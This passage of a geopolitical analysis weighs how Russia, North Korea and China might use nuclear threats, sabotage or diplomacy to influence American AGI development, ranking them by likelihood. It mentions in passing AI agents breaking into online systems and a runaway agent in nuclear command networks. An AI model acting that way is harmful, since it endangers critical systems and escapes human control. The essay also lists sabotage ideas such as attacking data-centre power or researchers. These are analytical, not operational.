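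The incident line still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). There seems to be no public account of what the November talks produced.

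These talks make a Chinese nuclear threat only slightly less likely. They deal with accidents, hackers and terrorists, which both governments fear. But a nuclear threat could come from China's fear of how far ahead the United States may get, and the talks don't limit that. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. McGuire thinks the modest results of that summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

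### North Korea

North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear use in September 2022. It allows a nuclear strike if an attack on the country's leadership, its nuclear command or its important strategic sites has begun or seems imminent, whether or not the attacker uses nuclear weapons. It also allows a nuclear strike to seize the initiative in a war. If an attack endangers the command system that Kim Jong Un controls, North Korean forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

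North Korea's law also allows nuclear use in any catastrophic crisis that threatens the state's existence and the people's safety and leaves no other choice. Unlike Russia's condition on conventional attacks, this catch-all condition does not clearly require an attack, so the law comes closer than Russia's doctrine to allowing nuclear use over another country's AGI.

North Korea's forces are much less suited to such a threat. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads. Its longest-range missiles appear able to reach the whole United States, but it has tested them on steep trajectories, which don't show whether a warhead would survive re-entry at full range. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, built mainly to stop a small attack. The interceptors might fail, so a president could not ignore a North Korean threat, but he might respond by trying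 to destroy the arsenal first, which would not be a sensible option against Russia.

North Korea has no obvious reason to want a halt to AGI. It trains no frontier models, and its isolated economy has few export markets to lose. Kim Jong Un has watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI and in 2025 called AI for drones a top priority, but he doesn't seem to have said anything publicly about AGI.

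Kim Jong Un's main worry would be software that finds his missile launchers. If an enemy used AI to find and destroy 90 per cent of them, North Korea would be left with a handful of warheads, while Russia would still have well over a hundred after the same proportional loss. Of the three arsenals, North Korea's would probably be the first to become vulnerable. North Korea therefore has a strong reason to threaten retaliation for particular military uses of AI, even though it has little interest in the race to build AGI.

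North Korea has a long record of nuclear threats. In 2013 it claimed the right to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike on the United States, and in 2017 it announced a plan to fire missiles into the sea around Guam. It has also coerced an American company over a product, but without nuclear weapons. In 2014 hackers whom the US government identified as North Korean wrecked computers at Sony Pictures, then threatened cinemas that planned to show a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong Un. Sony cancelled the wide release, but a week later it put the film online and in some cinemas. The attack took few resources and succeeded briefly and in part, and Kim could try the same against an AI company.

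### Britain, France, India and Pakistan

The other nuclear powers rank lower mainly because they have no quarrel with the United States that would justify such a risk. Britain and France could hit American cities from their submarines, but they are American allies and would expect to share some of the benefits of an American AGI. Britain also depends on the United States for its missiles. India and Pakistan built their arsenals to deter each other and, in India's case, China. Neither has deployed a missile that can reach the American mainland. India has its own no-first-use policy and wants American investment in AI, while Pakistan has directed its nuclear threats at India.

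### What Russia could do instead

Russian companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. In November 2025 the Russian and Chinese governments set up a joint working group on AI and a council of experts to advise it, and promised to train specialists and develop infrastructure together, according to MeteoWeb's *Russia e Cina rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Using Chinese models is probably Russia's cheapest way to avoid falling further behind in everyday uses of AI.

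It also leaves Russia dependent on decisions it has no part in. Bessent said in May that the United States and China wanted to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", TAG24 reported. The simplest way to do that is to stop publishing the weights of the most capable models. An agreement aimed at hackers and terrorists could then cut off Russia's supply of new Chinese models. Putin's warning about a foreign supplier's "button" applies to China too, although a company that has already downloaded a model can keep using it.

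Russia has more relevant experience in sabotage and espionage than in building AI. Its foreign intelligence service got into American government agencies and technology companies in 2020 by hiding malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software. Western officials also blamed Russian military intelligence for parcels that caught fire at courier depots in Germany and Britain in 2024. Anyone able to carry out those parcel attacks could probably also damage a transformer outside a data centre.

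Delaney, writing about China, mentions hiring criminals inside the United States to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections, and, more drastically, killing leading AI researchers. Even a false claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model might make the Pentagon hesitate to trust that model with anything important. Russia could use the same methods.

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that covert attacks are hard to deter with threats of retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to punish. That makes sabotage much safer for Russia than an ultimatum. Secret sabotage gives Russia no leverage, though, because a government that doesn't know who attacked it, or why, cannot give the attacker what it wants. Russia could delay a training run this way, but to change American policy it would have to hint that it was responsible, which would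 bring back much of the danger of an ultimatum.

Espionage would help Russia less than sabotage would, because Russia has too few chips to make much use of stolen model weights. Spying would be most useful for learning how close an American company was to AGI, so that Moscow did not start a crisis over a rumour.

**Joint projects with the United States.** On 27 November Putin's envoy Dmitriev said he could imagine Russia, the United States and China having a joint data centre within two to three years, perhaps running on cheap Russian energy. He admitted the idea "may seem premature", according to TASS's *RDIF CEO says could see Russia, US, China working together* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Russia, China and the US discuss joint data center* (2026) noted that he gave no site, size, cost or participating companies, and that it is unclear whether anyone in Washington or Beijing has discussed the plan.

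The United States is unlikely to agree soon. Its export controls ban the sale of advanced AI chips to Russia, Ukrainian drones have hit Russian data centres, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. Even if the three countries built the site, its American owners would probably not train their best models there, because Russian intelligence could reach the hardware.

The proposal may still be useful to Moscow in its wider dealings with Washington. Defence24 reports that American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November after a nine-month break. Dmitriev can offer energy and business as part of a settlement that also lifts sanctions. A nuclear threat over American AI would ruin that offer, so the Kremlin has a good reason not to make such a threat as long as it thinks a deal is possible.

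**Bargaining for a place in AI talks.** Two days after the Washington summit, the Russian historian Andrei Sidorov regretted that the United States and China had invited no one else to their AI dialogue. He blamed Russia's weakness in AI, saying the two countries were talking to each other because they led in the technology (Vesti.ru, *Историк отметил важность участия России в диалоге США и Китая по вопросу ИИ*, 2026). No Russian official appears to have publicly asked to join.

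Russian officials have instead asked for talks that include every country. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in August that countries should discuss AI universally and not in separate blocs, Vesti.ru reported. He complained about Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and other AI components, and spoke more warmly of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China announced in July with Russia among the founders. But Russia is one of China's many AI partners. China made AI agreements with 28 countries at the conference where it announced the organization, according to Asia Times (2026). A UN General Assembly committee also approved Russia's resolution on AI, Defence24 reports, but neither the UN General Assembly nor the new organization can restrain an American company.

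Russia would find it hard to bargain because it has no AI programme worth stopping. Delaney thinks China could offer to limit its AI development in return for an American slowdown, which would make the bargain easier for Washington to accept. Russia could offer limits on nuclear weapons, an end to cyberattacks or help with inspections. Those offers might interest an American president, but Russia could more naturally trade them for American concessions on missile defence or sanctions than on AI.

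Russia has a much better case for joining talks about accidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A runaway AI agent would be at least as dangerous in a Russian command network as in a Chinese one, regardless of how poor Russia's language models are. Washington and Moscow could build on their 2013 agreement to use the centres that exchange nuclear notifications for warnings about cyber incidents as well, though it is unclear how much of that arrangement still works.

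The leaders may have come close to such talks in Shenzhen. Pogled.info, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported beforehand that limits on AI in nuclear command were the main subject left on the draft agenda for the three-way meeting. Pogled.info is not a very reliable outlet, and the joint declaration did not mention AI. If the report was right, though, Russia nearly got into AI talks because of its arsenal, without threatening anyone.

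### Would Russia try to stop a Chinese AGI?

A Chinese AGI could be as dangerous to Russia as an American one. China shares a border of more than 4,000 kilometres with Russia, has a far larger economy and already supplies many of the goods that Russia cannot buy from the West. If China also had AGI, Russia would have little left to bargain with. Russia has not always trusted China. In 1969 it hinted at a nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked Russian military files, more than a decade old, that included exercises for a nuclear response to a Chinese invasion.

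In purely nuclear terms, China would be easier for Russia to threaten than the United States. Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China, and many of its shorter-range weapons could reach Chinese territory. But China could still destroy Moscow and many other Russian cities in retaliation.

Russia is nevertheless less likely to threaten China, because it has much more to lose from a quarrel. China could cut off trade, electronics and AI models without using force, while the United States has already imposed most of the sanctions it reasonably can. Russian leaders may also expect better treatment from Beijing. Lavrov seemed pleased when he said that, by some professional estimates he trusted, China was moving faster and more effectively than the United States in AI. If Russian leaders became afraid, they would probably start by privately asking Beijing for guarantees and access.

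### Could Russia and China act together?

Russia and China already cooperate against American military technology. In May 2025 Putin and Xi jointly criticised Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, as destabilising. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists their growing overall coordination among the factors likely to make it hard for the United States to deal with them on AI and nuclear weapons. A joint statement that nobody may use AI to attack nuclear command systems would be an easy next step, and it wouldn't require China to give up its no-first-use policy.

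A joint Russian and Chinese nuclear threat to stop an American AGI is much less likely. China would risk its talks with Washington and its own AI companies, because the obvious American response would be to demand that China stop developing AGI too. Beijing might prefer to let Moscow make the threat alone. If it worked, China would take the lead in AI after Russia had taken the risk of nuclear war. Before agreeing to that, Putin would want a firm promise of a share in Chinese AGI, but he could not make Xi keep it.

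China also treats Russia as the junior partner in AI and wants an independent relationship with Washington. Like Russia, it says the UN should have a central role in governing AI, but it calls its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. WGCU reported that in Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport and sat beside him at dinner, while a smaller delegation received Putin, who sat at another table. These differences in protocol are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that China is about to join Russia in a nuclear confrontation with the United States.

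### How the ranking changes with the type of leverage

No well-known expert survey, forecast or simulation seems to estimate how likely Russia is to use nuclear leverage over AGI, or to compare it with other nuclear powers. Delaney's probabilities are about China. Kreps et al. and Rendall et al. treat the race mainly as one between the United States and China. The rankings below are therefore based on judgement.

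None of the three is likely to openly demand a halt to building AGI. Russia is the most likely to, but not by much, because it has the arsenal and the motive but would be asking Washington for an enormous concession. North Korea is second because it readily makes extreme threats. It might demand a halt as propaganda, but few people would believe it. China is the least likely as long as it still hopes to build AGI itself.

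North Korea is at least as likely as Russia to threaten retaliation for a particular military use of AI. Its 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, and its arsenal is the most vulnerable to better tracking. Russia's doctrine contains a similar but vaguer threat. China would be slower to make such a threat, because answering a cyberattack with nuclear weapons would break its no-first-use pledge.

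Russia is clearly the most likely of the three to use an implied nuclear threat to get AI technology or a seat in negotiations. China's AI companies already give it a seat. North Korea has used its nuclear programme to win aid before, most notably in 1994, when the United States promised it fuel oil and two reactors in return for freezing the programme. But it would probably ask for food, money or sanctions relief before asking for chips.

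Russia and China are most closely matched on sabotage backed by nuclear signals. China is probably more capable of sabotage. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had got into the networks of American power and water companies, apparently to prepare for a future conflict. China also cares more about who wins the AI race. Of the three countries, it would be the most likely to hack an American AI laboratory secretly, but Russia would be more likely to combine an attack with reminders of its nuclear weapons, as Putin did when he invaded Ukraine.

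China's restraint depends on its belief that it can still catch up. If American companies pulled far ahead and tighter export controls left China without enough chips, Chinese leaders would have the same motive as Russia's leaders, along with far more money and a growing arsenal. China could then become the most likely of the three to use nuclear leverage over AGI.
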